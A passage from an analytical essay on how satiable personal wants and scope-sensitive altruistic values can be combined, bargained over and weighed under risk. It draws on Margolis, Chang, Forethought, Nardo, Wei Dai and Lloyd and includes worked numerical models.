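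The rule explains how one man can pursue profit in business and serve the public conscientiously in high office. A firm in a competitive market can do little except sell what customers want, while a senior official's decisions affect many people. Crawl Across the Ocean also cites, as support for Margolis, an experiment in which people cooperated at very different rates in the same game depending on whether the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". This support is weak because the name changed neither what the players had already given nor what their next move would do for the group. Better evidence comes from public goods experiments, in which people choose how much to pay into a common pot. Margolis (2004), in *Cognition and Extended (NSNX) Rational Choice*, reanalysed two series of these experiments with a later version of his model. Each of his three tests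 supported the model, though each also revealed what he called a cognitive complication.

### Whether anything ranks the two

Margolis's rule describes behaviour, whereas Sidgwick's worry was about what people have reason to do. Ruth Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, answers the worry with the case of a runner leading a marathon in its last mile who sees a stranger drowning in a pond. If she stops, she loses the race. Clearly she ought to stop, even if she cares nothing for morality and nobody would ever find out. So at least some conflicts between morality and a person's own good have an answer. Chang also points out that Sidgwick confessed he couldn't see how to bring the two together but didn't show that nobody could.

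Chang explains where the answer comes from by comparing the runner's choice to a committee's choice between two philosophers. Aye is highly original but knows no history, and Bea is quite unoriginal but slightly better at history. The committee should choose Aye, because philosophical talent includes both qualities and Aye has more of it. Chang proposes that some more comprehensive value, which includes both the stranger's life and the race, settles the runner's conflict in the same way. Such values usually have no name, so she uses "prumorality" as a placeholder for whatever matters in a conflict of this kind.

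Chang argues, against a simpler view, that the two values and the circumstances don't settle the matter by themselves. Something else has to fix what the choice is about, because the same circumstance can count in opposite directions. A victim's distance weakens the reason to help when the question is what duty requires, but strengthens it when the question is what a saint would do, because helping someone distant goes further beyond duty.

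A sceptic could say that a nameless value is only a label for a verdict we already reached. Chang admits that nobody can explain what holds the parts of such a value together, but she notes that the same is true of beauty and philosophical talent, and few people doubt that those are real. The runner's case makes it hard to believe that reasoning can never help us choose. It helps the woman with the bank account much less, because she already knows that a life outweighs a dinner and wants to know how many dinners to give up.

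Economists had a similar argument. Etzioni (1986), in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, held that people pursue at least two irreducible sources of value, pleasure and morality. Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, observed that it is hard to say what choosing means if the chooser can't rank the options in some way. Both can be right if a person gives each outcome two separate scores and then ranks outcomes by some function of the two, the simplest being their sum.

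### Adding the two scores

Suppose the person has R units of resources. They spend x units on their satiable wants, which score 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. This score rises quickly and then levels off near 1: one unit brings it to 63%, 2.3 units to 90% and 4.6 units to 99%. The other R − x units go to the scope-sensitive value, which scores the fraction of all the resources that it receives. The total is

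V = (1 − e^(−x)) + (R − x)/R.

A little more spending on the satiable wants raises their score at a rate of e^(−x) per unit and lowers the other score at a rate of 1/R. The division is best when these rates are equal, so e^(−x) = 1/R, and x is ln R, the natural logarithm of R.

| Total units (R) | Units spent on satiable wants | Satiable score | Scope-sensitive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 90% | 77% |
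| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 95.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 billion | 23 | 99.99999999% | 99.9999998% |

On this model, the conflict between the two kinds of values nearly disappears when resources are abundant. Someone with ten units has to accept a real loss on both sides. Someone with ten billion spends 23 units on private wants and gives away the rest, and neither score is measurably below its maximum. The combined loss, compared with having everything for both purposes at once, is (1 + ln R)/R, where R is the person's total resources. This is 0.33 for the poorer person and about two billionths for the richer one.

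Abundance also makes it less important to get the weights right. If private wants count a thousand times as much as before, the best level of private spending, x, rises from ln(R) to ln(1,000R), an increase of 6.9 units whatever the total R. With ten units in all, private spending rises from 2.3 units to 9.2, which leaves almost nothing for strangers. With ten billion, it rises from 23 units to 30.

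Margolis's rule makes just as little difference to a rich person. Suppose Smith multiplies the value of his next private unit by the ratio of what he has given to what he has kept, so that someone who has given away nine-tenths gives his private wants nine times their usual weight. With ten units, he keeps 3.1 instead of 2.3. With ten billion, he still keeps only about 42, even though the weight has risen to more than two hundred million, because his private wants are satisfied by then.

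The formula scores the scope-sensitive value as a fraction of whatever resources exist, so each unit spent on strangers counts for less as the total grows. But someone who cares about strangers one by one shouldn't care less about each of them after learning that they can help more people. If each unit given away adds a fixed score k instead, the best amount to keep for private use is ln(1/k), as long as k is below 1 and the person has that much. With k at 0.1, this is 2.3 units whether the person has ten or ten billion, so the satiable wants stay 90% satisfied however large the fortune grows. If k is 1 or more, the person keeps nothing at any level of wealth.

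So the claim about abundance needs qualifying when the weights are fixed per unit. As resources grow, the scope-sensitive score still approaches its maximum, but the private loss, which can't exceed 1, may not shrink. After a windfall, a person who already has 2.3 units and scores strangers at a fixed 0.1 each would give all of it away, while a person who scores them as a fraction of the total would keep a little.

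### What rich people do with their money

Few people with large windfalls behave in either way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, sets out the argument that wealth should shift spending towards altruism, then compares it with how much billionaires give. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which at a real return of 5% would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. According to the table, if one unit is a million dollars, someone with only $10 million would give away $7.7 million.

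Some billionaires may plan to give more later, and one year's donations would not include those gifts. Forethought also suggests that some self-interested wants may have no limit. A person could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, want ever more shrines to their own image, or collect galaxies as a hobby.

The roughly logarithmic shapes that the surveys found, for happiness and for concern about others, would also explain the billionaires' behavior without assuming any exotic wants. Suppose a person with wealth R keeps x and gives the rest to strangers, and values both uses logarithmically, with a weight of 0.94 on the private part and 0.06 on the other. Setting the gain from the next dollar equal on both sides gives 0.94/x = 0.06/(R − x), so R − x is 6% of R. This person gives away 6% at every level of wealth and never reaches the point where nearly everything goes to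 strangers. The loss on each side from getting only a share of the fortune instead of all of it is also the same for a billionaire as for a clerk.

One number for all billionaires can't confirm this model, and many other weights and shapes would also fit that number. But the happy result in the table depends on private wants levelling off towards a ceiling. If each extra dollar merely matters less than the one before, getting richer may not bring the two kinds of value closer to agreement. Crawl Across the Ocean reports that Margolis expected richer people to give a higher proportion of their resources. Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give, and thinks the correlation might even be negative within rich countries.

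### Nardo's bargain

Nardo reaches a similar division by a different route. In a footnote, he treats mundane and exotic values as two parties bargaining over near and distant resources. Here x is no longer an amount. It is the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y is the fraction of distant resources that does. The scores are

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) for the mundane side, and

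U_e = x + 100y for the exotic side.

If the two sides can't agree, each receives half of everything and scores 50.5. If the mundane side gets all the near resources and the exotic side gets all the distant ones, each scores 100. If that allocation is reversed, each scores 1.

Nardo applies two standard theories of bargaining. Nash's solution picks the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same proportion of the largest gain it could get. Both pick the corner where each side scores 100, because the sum of the two scores, 101 − 99x + 99y, reaches its maximum of 200 only at that corner, where the two sides share it equally.

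Neither party in the example has modest wants, although it seems to show how people with modest wants can live with people who have boundless ones. Both functions are linear, so the last per cent of the near resources adds as much to the mundane score as the first. The parties separate entirely because they want different resources. If we replace every 100 with a 1, so that neither side cares where its resources are, whatever one side gains the other loses, and no bargain can improve on the equal split.

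The two 100s also have different sources. If there are a hundred times as many distant resources as near ones, the exotic side's 100 follows from valuing every unit equally, wherever it is. The mundane side values the near stock a hundred times as much as the distant stock, even though the near stock is a hundred times smaller. Each near unit must therefore count 10,000 times as much as each distant one, which only a strong attachment to place could produce.

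Elsewhere in the essay, Nardo defends a division in which exotic values receive 99% of the cosmos and mundane values 1%. He says each share is 99% as good as the whole cosmos for the values that receive it. This argument does depend on satiation, but not on location, since any 1% would do. In the model with R units, satiable wants are 99% satisfied at 4.6 units, so the cosmos must contain at least 460 units for a 1% share to satisfy them that fully.

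Locality and satiability each give a reason to expect harmony, and a value could have one without the other. The woman who wants ever more oaks in her own valley could strike Nardo's bargain with someone who cares about distant galaxies. A man who would enjoy a few good dinners anywhere needs very little, even though he and the utilitarian could use the same resources. Neither reason applies to the dynast, who wants his family to own ever more, wherever it is.

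Bargaining is an odd model of a single mind because it is unclear what would happen if a person's two kinds of value failed to agree. Adding their scores avoids this problem and gives the same corner allocation, with any weight on the exotic score from a hundredth to a hundred times that on the mundane one. What happens without agreement matters more between separate people. If the exotic side would take 90% of everything when talks failed, Nash's solution would still be the corner allocation, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would also give the exotic side about 7% of the near resources. That would lower the mundane side's score by more than seven points and raise the exotic side's by less than a tenth of a point.

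### Trade between people

In Forethought's example of such a bargain, most people hold common-sense views, on which a utopia of a hundred billion people is nearly as good as a future can be. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The first group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the second fills every other galaxy they can reach. Each group gets almost everything it wants. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, enough for one per inhabitant of the utopia. Nardo cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues that expanding alien civilisations might leave humanity as few as 100,000 galaxies. Even then, the utilitarians would give up only 0.001% of the galaxies.

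The utilitarians could be a small minority with little wealth. Forethought compares them to a collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because the other owners would rather have his money. In the same way, people who care only about the Milky Way would sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply.

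That price depends on who else wants the resources. Forethought guesses that if 1% of people have altruistic preferences, they would make up about 10% of those whose preferences are roughly linear in resources. The others might want galaxies for their own pleasure or for a rival ideology, and trade would do much less to satisfy them all. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other. Groups might do better if one thing could serve both their aims. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create beings who are blissful and wise. But Forethought doubts that any compromise would achieve much when each side's best use of resources is very specific.

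The timing of the bargain also matters, because most of the parties hold both kinds of value. Suppose a man values x units of private goods at 1 − e^(−x), and each distant galaxy used as he would like at one millionth. While he has nothing, five units are worth 0.993 to him, and a thousand galaxies would add only 0.001, so he would accept the five units and leave the galaxies to others. Once he is rich and already has five units, the galaxies are nearly all he has left to bargain for, and he wants as many as he can get. Forethought concludes that people like him would be much harder to satisfy in a later bargain.

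Nardo concedes that taking almost all the stars "isn't nice", but he argues that we should measure shares by how much people care about what they receive. Theories that equated value with a quantity of gold, land or labour have a poor record, and he expects a theory based on stars to do no better. His argument is convincing for one person dividing their own fortune, since nobody is cheated, but less so for division between groups, because stars are also a source of power. In Nardo's own numbers, the exotic side would still gain a point by seizing the near resources, and the mundane side would lose a hundred. People with linear values never stop wanting more, so the inhabitants of the small share need some protection. Nardo hopes that defending a region will prove easier than conquering it, but he puts only a 30% chance on such a division lasting.

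Threats could do more damage than greed. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. Carrying out even a few threats might undo the gains from trade. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. The total value is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

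People with modest, local values are safer from threats about distant galaxies, which they don't care about. But they are easy to threaten at home, because holding one city or one family hostage takes very few resources. Forethought thinks such threats are worth trying hard to prevent, even if doing so has some downsides, but it isn't confident that the various sides would agree to a legal system that could prevent them, or that the system would last.

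## Choosing under risk when one person holds both kinds

A rich person dividing a known fortune can satisfy their satiable wants with a small share and devote the rest to the scope-sensitive ones. Some choices can't be divided this way. A person or a whole civilisation may have to choose between a safe future of modest size and a small chance of an enormous one, with ruin if the attempt fails. Taking that chance puts the satiable wants at risk too, however few resources they need.

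### What gambles reveal

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure value with gambles. Their method assigns the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. It then compares getting any outcome in between for certain with a gamble that gives either the best or the worst. If the two are equally good when the chance of the best is 30%, the outcome has a value of 0.3.

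The method requires a person's preferences to meet four conditions. The person can compare any two prospects. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs the others however small its probability. And if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble that includes A as a prize to the same gamble with B in place of A. Moorhouse and MacAskill limit their formal analysis to moral views that meet these conditions.

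Gambles can tell apart the four shapes from the start of the report. The test is to offer an amount for certain, then ask how large a prize would make an even chance of winning it, with nothing otherwise, just as good:

| Shape | Prize that matches 5 certain units | Prize that matches 1,000 certain units |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 10 units | 10 | No prize is enough |
| Bounded but never full | 20 | No prize is enough |
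| Logarithmic | 35 | 1,002,000 |
| Linear | 10 | 2,000 |

When a person already has five units, a capped value and a linear one lead to the same choice, so small gambles can't distinguish them. At a thousand units, anyone whose value has a low ceiling refuses every prize, because half of the maximum value is less than the value of what they already have. Someone with a logarithmic value accepts once the prize reaches about a million units.

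*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a LessWrong essay, defines these shapes by an agent's attitude to gambles. A concave agent prefers to get a gamble's average payoff for certain, a linear agent is indifferent, and a convex agent prefers the gamble. The essay also includes a guess that people's value for resources is probably convex at first, then concave for a while, and finally linear, once they have arranged their own surroundings and altruism takes over.

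The additive mix produces the last two stages of that curve. When each unit given to strangers adds a fixed 0.1, the person keeps the first 2.3 units, each of which adds less than the one before. They give away every unit after that, and their total rises by 0.1 per unit without levelling off. Gambles over large amounts fall almost entirely on this straight part.

People also refuse gambles simply because they dislike risk, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would represent that dislike as a concave value function. The function can still predict their choices, but its concavity doesn't show that the thousandth life matters less to them than the first.

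### A safe future against a vast one

Suppose a woman can choose between a certain future and a gamble. The certain future fully meets her satiable wants and scores one unit on her far-reaching value. The gamble has probability *p* of meeting the same wants and scoring 10 billion units on her far-reaching value. Otherwise humanity goes extinct, which scores zero on both.

If she scales each value to run from 0 to 1, the safe future scores 1 for her satiable wants and one ten-billionth for her scope-sensitive ones. The gamble's expected score is 2*p*, so she should take it only if *p* is above about one half.

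Now suppose each far-reaching unit is worth a fixed 0.01 to her, on a scale where fully meeting her satiable wants is worth 1. The safe future scores 1.01. Success would score 100,000,001, so she should take the gamble if *p* is above about one in a hundred million. In general, if each unit is worth *k*, the gamble is better when *p* is above (1 + *k*)/(1 + 10 billion × *k*):

| Value of each far-reaching unit | Chance of success needed |
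|---|---|
| One ten-billionth (each value scaled from 0 to 1) | 1 in 2 |
| One billionth | 1 in 11 |
| One millionth | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 99 million |
| Far-reaching value alone, with no satiable wants | 1 in 10 billion |

If each far-reaching unit is worth 0.01, her satiable wants count for as much as a hundred of those units, so she needs about a hundred times the chance of winning that she would need without them. But she would still accept a 99.999% risk of extinction, while someone with only satiable wants would refuse the gamble unless winning were certain. In choices like this one, she acts almost as if she had only linear values.

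The weights she gives the two kinds of values hardly affected how she divided a large fortune, but in the gamble, changing them by a factor of a thousand can change the chance of winning she needs by a factor of nearly a thousand.

Her two kinds of values conflict only if the gamble puts everything at risk. If she could set aside enough to meet her private wants and gamble only the rest, both could favour taking the gamble, just as a rich investor can risk a fortune while keeping the house. But she can't keep such a reserve when the bad outcome is extinction.

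Many people will find her choice at 0.01 reckless. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. They say that linear views can seem fanatical because the gamble is vastly better on those views. They estimate that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies, so a 0.001% chance of filling them all is worth 200,000 galaxies on average, while common-sense utopia stays within one solar system.

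### Ways of setting the scale

A person's choices among gambles on one value don't fix the size of that value's unit, so adding two values together also requires deciding how their units compare.

If the woman already has firm preferences about gambles that involve both values, those preferences determine *k*. Suppose she would take the gamble above when *p* exceeds 10% and refuse it when *p* is lower. The formula then gives a *k* of about nine ten-billionths. But people seldom have firm preferences about such gambles, and their answers to survey questions about much simpler choices change with the wording.

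Philosophers have mostly studied the problem of finding a common unit in the case of someone who is unsure which of several moral views is correct and gives each a credence, or degree of confidence. A person who holds both kinds of value may have no doubt about either, so their weights would have to express how much each value matters to them. The problem is otherwise the same.

Range normalisation rescales each view's scores so that the distance from its worst outcome to its best is the same for every view. A variant equalises the distance from extinction to the best outcome instead. Both give an answer of one half in the woman's case because extinction is the worst outcome there.

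Variance normalisation rescales the views so that their scores all have the same standard deviation under a fixed probability distribution over all the outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord discussed it in a 2020 paper on statistical methods of comparison. The main argument for it, given by Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that it makes the stakes in general no higher for one view than for another.

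Suppose the starting distribution gives extinction a probability of 20%, the vast future 1% and the small safe future 79%. The woman's satiable scores for these are 0, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while her far-reaching units have a standard deviation of about a billion. Dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation makes full satisfaction of her private wants worth 2.5, and the vast future adds about 10. She should then take the gamble if its chance of success is above about 20%. If the distribution gave the vast future a probability of only one in a million, the vast future would add 1,000, and a chance of about 0.25% would be enough. The rarer vast futures are in the starting distribution, the more each unit in them counts. Anyone using this method therefore has to defend a particular distribution, and a dispute about values becomes partly a dispute about which distribution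 to use.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a pairwise method, which uses something two views already agree about to match their units. It can use a different point of agreement for each pair and then link the pairs in a chain.

### Three moral views on four scales

To show how much the choice matters, they compare three kinds of utilitarian view. On one, value has no limit in either direction. Another has a ceiling on good but no limit on bad. The last has limits on both. Their illustrative scores are:

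| | No limits | Limited above and below | Limited above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

With a credence of one third in each view, the average score for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. (The essay rounds this to 54%.) So a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as a guarantee of common-sense utopia. This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view.

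The pairwise method replaces that assumption with two others. The unlimited view and the view limited only above both count suffering linearly, so they naturally seem to agree about how bad the worst future is. To support this, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine lowering the ceiling on good until the limited view approaches negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. Plausibly, a negative utilitarian and an ordinary utilitarian agree about how bad suffering is and disagree only about happiness. The two views with a ceiling on good also seem to agree about the distance from zero to that ceiling.

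Applying these agreements to the table multiplies the unlimited view's scores by 10,000 and leaves the others unchanged. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unlimited view and 1 on each of the others, while common-sense utopia is worth 1, 0.8 and 0.8. Averaged across the three views, common-sense utopia is worth 0.026% of the best future, so a chance of about one in 3,800 of the best future would be as good as a certain common-sense utopia.

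The essay then compares two plans. The safe plan has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we score near-best futures and dystopias as the best and worst in the table, and express each result as a share of the best future's average score, the plans compare as follows:

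| Scale | Common-sense utopia | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.533 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise | 0.00026 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

On the scale from extinction to best, the 10% chance of dystopia counts very heavily against the ambitious plan because one view scores dystopia at −10,000. The scale from worst to best shrinks that view's scores so that its worst outcome counts for no more than one full range, and the ambitious plan comes out slightly ahead. On the pairwise scale, the ambitious plan is ahead by a factor of ten. Variance normalisation needs a distribution that isn't in the table, but Moorhouse and MacAskill, using their own assumptions, find the two plans close, with the safe one a little better.

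The scores are invented, so the exact ratios mean little. The unlimited view's score of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia is, if anything, too high, since on that view a flourishing Milky Way would be worth only one part in 20 billion. The reversals are more informative because they come from changing the scale while keeping each view's own preferences the same.

Moorhouse and MacAskill favour the variance and pairwise methods over the other two. They argue that under both methods, more is at stake between extinction and the best future on the unlimited view than on the limited views, so the unlimited view should have more influence over choices among good futures. They call comparisons between moral views "very thorny" and don't draw a strong conclusion.

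One person's values are easier to compare than rival moral theories, because people trade their own values against each other all the time. If the woman keeps 2.3 units for herself and gives away the next one, a unit for strangers is worth about 0.1 to her on the curve used earlier. That seems to be the natural scale for her, but if her concern for strangers is linear, she would have to gamble on the vast future at odds of about one in 900 million.

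Very few people would accept that, including people who give to charity. Someone who refuses could conclude that their concern for strangers isn't linear after all, which would fit the results of the scope tests. Or they might think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, or not want such tiny probabilities to guide them. An interviewer could begin to separate these reasons by offering a gamble that endangers nobody, such as a choice between saving ten distant strangers and taking the same small chance of saving billions.

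### News about the size of the universe

The best objection to range normalisation, which scales each view by its best and worst outcomes, concerns what happens when people learn that better outcomes are possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unlimited view, the best feasible future became over a billion times better. Anyone using range normalisation would then have had to give that view less than a billionth of its former weight, even in choices whose effects hadn't changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

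Suppose the woman first believes that 10 units is the most there could ever be, so that each unit is worth 0.1. She would give up the safe future for a gamble on 10 units if the chance of success were above 55%. Then she learns that 10 billion units are possible, which gives her no new information about either option. Each unit is now worth one ten-billionth, and she would gamble on the same 10 units only if success were nearly certain.

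The table that showed a rich person almost completely satisfying both kinds of value used this same kind of scale, so it is open to the same objection.

Variance normalisation avoids the difficulty provided that its distribution was fixed before the news and already allowed for universes of very different sizes. If the woman drew up a new distribution after the news, the spread of her far-reaching scores would grow with the universe, and each unit would again count for less.

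### A deal nobody made

In a 2014 essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai considered the size of the universe and asked whether the "astronomical waste" in ours might be too small to care about. Astronomical waste is the value that goes unrealised while the resources of space stay unused. *Astronomical waste*, a guide to the subject on LessWrong, reports that utilitarians usually respond that avoiding a permanent failure to settle space matters even more than settling it quickly.

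Wei Dai imagined two people who don't yet know whether the universe can support an almost unimaginable amount of computation or only about 10¹²⁰ operations. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, a million dollars, if the universe is the smaller kind, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Tom accepts these lopsided terms because money could do much more good in the larger universe, and Eve accepts because the size of the universe doesn't affect what she can buy.

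If the parts of one person could bargain as Tom and Eve do, they would want a similar deal. Suppose a woman's personal wants and her far-reaching value each control half of her spare time, and that she considers a small universe and a large one equally likely. Her personal wants benefit equally from each hour in either universe, but an hour spent on the far future does a billion times as much good in the large one. The two parts could agree to these shares:

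| | Small universe | Large universe |
|---|---|---|
| Personal wants | 100% | 40% |
| Far-reaching value | 0% | 60% |

The personal part gets an expected 70% of her spare time, up from 50%. The far-reaching part does a fifth more good in expectation, because its loss in the small universe is negligible compared with its gain in the large one. If the universe then turns out to be small, she owes the far-reaching part nothing and should spend all her spare time on herself.

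*All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a similar pact between two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who don't know whether they will both end up with 10 gold pieces or both with 40. Vespasian, whose value is convex, agrees to give the concave Amicus some gold if they each get 10, and Amicus agrees to give Vespasian the same amount if they each get 40. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, Amicus values gold by its square root, Vespasian values it by its square, and they agree on five pieces. The pact then raises Amicus's expected score from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025.

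Such a pact gives the far-reaching value more influence when the universe is large, whereas range normalisation reduces the weight of each unit. The pact works more like assigning a fixed weight to each unit. If the two parts would exchange influence at different rates in different universes, each could gain by giving up some influence in the universe where that part valued it less and taking some where it valued it more, at least until one part had no influence left to give up.

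Our universe seems to be one of the small ones in Wei Dai's example. He therefore asked whether the part of him that cared about astronomical waste should act as if it had already traded away its influence here, on the view that a person should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning which universe they were in. But he still cared about the waste, and he presented the conflict as a puzzle. He returned to it in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), where he allowed that a total utilitarian might reject the argument and instead look for sources of value much greater than any our universe can offer.

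### What the parts would be owed

The friends' pact binds them because they made it and each took a real risk. The woman never made such a pact between her far-reaching value and her personal wants, and she never staked any of her time on one. Similarly, people who would have bought fire insurance if someone had offered it can't claim for a fire. An argument from a hypothetical deal also depends on when the deal would have been made. If she had thought at 20 that a large universe was very unlikely and at 30 that it was probable, the terms would have been different at each age.

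The philosopher Harry Lloyd gives another reply in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He treats each moral view as the owner of a share of a person's resources, in proportion to the person's credence in it. The views can make contracts about the future, but Lloyd doesn't hold them to contracts that depended on ignorance. Instead, he asks what they would have agreed to earlier if they had known what the person knows now.

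In Lloyd's example, two views share 100 units equally, and there is a 20% chance of another 100 later. The first view strongly objects to what the second would buy with its later units. It therefore lets the second view spend all the present units, and in return the second promises to spend about 25 of its 50 later units as the first prefers. If the later units arrive, the contract divides them 75 to 25 in the first view's favour. If both had known that the units would arrive, the second view would have promised only about five, making the division 55 to 45. Lloyd says the person should choose 55 to 45, because otherwise the "dead hand" of their past evidence would govern them.

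In a forum reply, Lloyd says this approach should resolve Wei Dai's puzzle. If the parts had known the universe was small, the far-reaching part would not have traded its influence here for influence in a large universe that doesn't exist, so each part would keep its original half.

Lloyd's rule removes the benefit of insuring against the unknown. If the woman expects to cancel every agreement once she learns how things turned out, her parts can't gain from betting on the size of the universe, even though the bet would have been good by the standards of both. This loss may not matter much to her for deals that nobody made, but it matters more for agreements she makes from now on, while the size of the universe is still uncertain. If she has already spent years on personal projects, on the understanding that far-reaching ones would come first if the universe proved large, she has a good reason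 to keep to the terms.

### Bargaining without a common scale

Some philosophers think the search for a common scale is a mistake. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops Lloyd's idea of ownership into the Moral Marketplace Theory. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a view on which money does five times as much good spent on deworming pills as on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view on which the reverse is true. If she puts the views on one scale and maximises the expected total, she gives everything to deworming. On the marketplace theory she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, because she divides her money between the views in proportion to her credence in each and spends each share on what is best according to that view.

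The views trade whenever both would gain. In another case, Jane is torn between a view that wants more births and one that wants fewer. If half of her money went to each view's favourite charity, the effects would cancel out. Both views place some value on bed nets against malaria, so they agree to spend everything on those. Kaczmarek and colleagues select the agreement using Nash's solution, which gives the same result even if all of one view's scores are multiplied by ten. A view therefore can't dominate a decision just by assigning enormous value to its favourite outcome. They give the example of a religion that the donor thinks is almost certainly false, but on which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. On the marketplace theory, that religion controls only its own tiny share of the donor's money.

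A choice between a safe future and a vast one can't be split like a donation. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. The person can then choose an option that is better than the lottery on both views, if there is one. Suppose the woman's two values have equal chances of deciding, and the vast future of 10 billion units has a 50% chance of success. The lottery then has an expected score of 0.75 for her satiable wants and about 2.5 billion units for her far-reaching value. An option with a 90% chance of 5 billion units would raise these to 0.9 and 4.5 billion, so she can tell that it is better for both values without putting them on a common scale.

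Without a middle option, the two sides may have nothing to agree on, and the choice is then made by lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it is acceptable to leave a grave moral choice to chance. Their alternative is to choose whatever the lottery would most probably select. If both sides hold equal numbers of tickets, the options tie and either is permissible.

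Ownership also requires assigning each value a share. When a person is unsure which moral view is true, her credences supply the shares, but the woman may be completely sure that she values both her friends and distant strangers. She would then have to decide how large each value's share should be. That decision would largely settle how she weighs the two values against each other, as a common scale would have done, but it can't lead her to take a one-in-a-hundred-million gamble merely because the prize is large.

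The result also depends on which decisions the values bargain over together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny, who has equal credence in two moral views, faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One view gives little weight to the first decision and great weight to the second, and the other view has the opposite priorities. If the views bargain over both decisions together, each gets its way on the one that matters more to it, so Jenny lets two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. If they bargain over each decision separately, they can't trade one for the other.

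The woman's values could trade in the same way if her private wants were only 90% satisfied. Her far-reaching value could offer to satisfy them fully in exchange for consent to the gamble. Her private wants would do better with this trade if the gamble had a 99.9% chance of success, but at 50% they would do better if the lottery decided. With equal tickets, the trade would benefit them only if the chance of success were above about 82%, and a larger prize would not lower that threshold.

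## Whether a bounded value stays bounded in a large universe

A low ceiling on a person's far-reaching value makes them refuse gambles on a vast future, at least if none of what they value exists yet. But the universe may already contain a great deal of it, and the effect then depends on whether the ceiling applies to everything that exists or only to what humanity adds.

### Adding to what already exists

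Suppose a value depends on N, the number of flourishing civilisations in the whole universe, through the rule v(N) = N/(N + 1,000), which is bounded because it keeps rising with N but never reaches 1. If there are no civilisations yet, the first thousand adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.17. If a million already exist, a thousand more adds 0.000000997 and the next thousand adds 0.000000995. These additions are tiny but almost equal, so over this range the value behaves almost like a linear one.

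Some algebra explains this. If M civilisations exist whatever anyone does, adding n more raises the value by

v(M + n) − v(M) = 1,000/(M + 1,000) × n/(n + M + 1,000).

The first factor shrinks every addition by the same proportion, so it can't affect a choice between two ways of adding civilisations. The second factor is the original curve with M + 1,000 in place of 1,000. So the more civilisations already exist, the more we would have to add before returns fall off, and below that number the curve is nearly straight.

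| Civilisations already there | Value of a thousand more | Chance of an unlimited prize that matches a certain thousand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| One million | about a millionth | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One trillion | about 10⁻¹⁸ | about 1 in a billion |

In an otherwise empty universe, someone with this value would refuse to swap a thousand civilisations for a 10% chance of 20,000. If there were a million civilisations elsewhere, the same person would accept, because the gamble would then be about twice as good as keeping the thousand.

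Moorhouse and MacAskill use this reasoning to argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. Leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Whatever humanity does would change the total by a tiny proportion, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough interval, so value would still increase almost linearly with what humanity adds.

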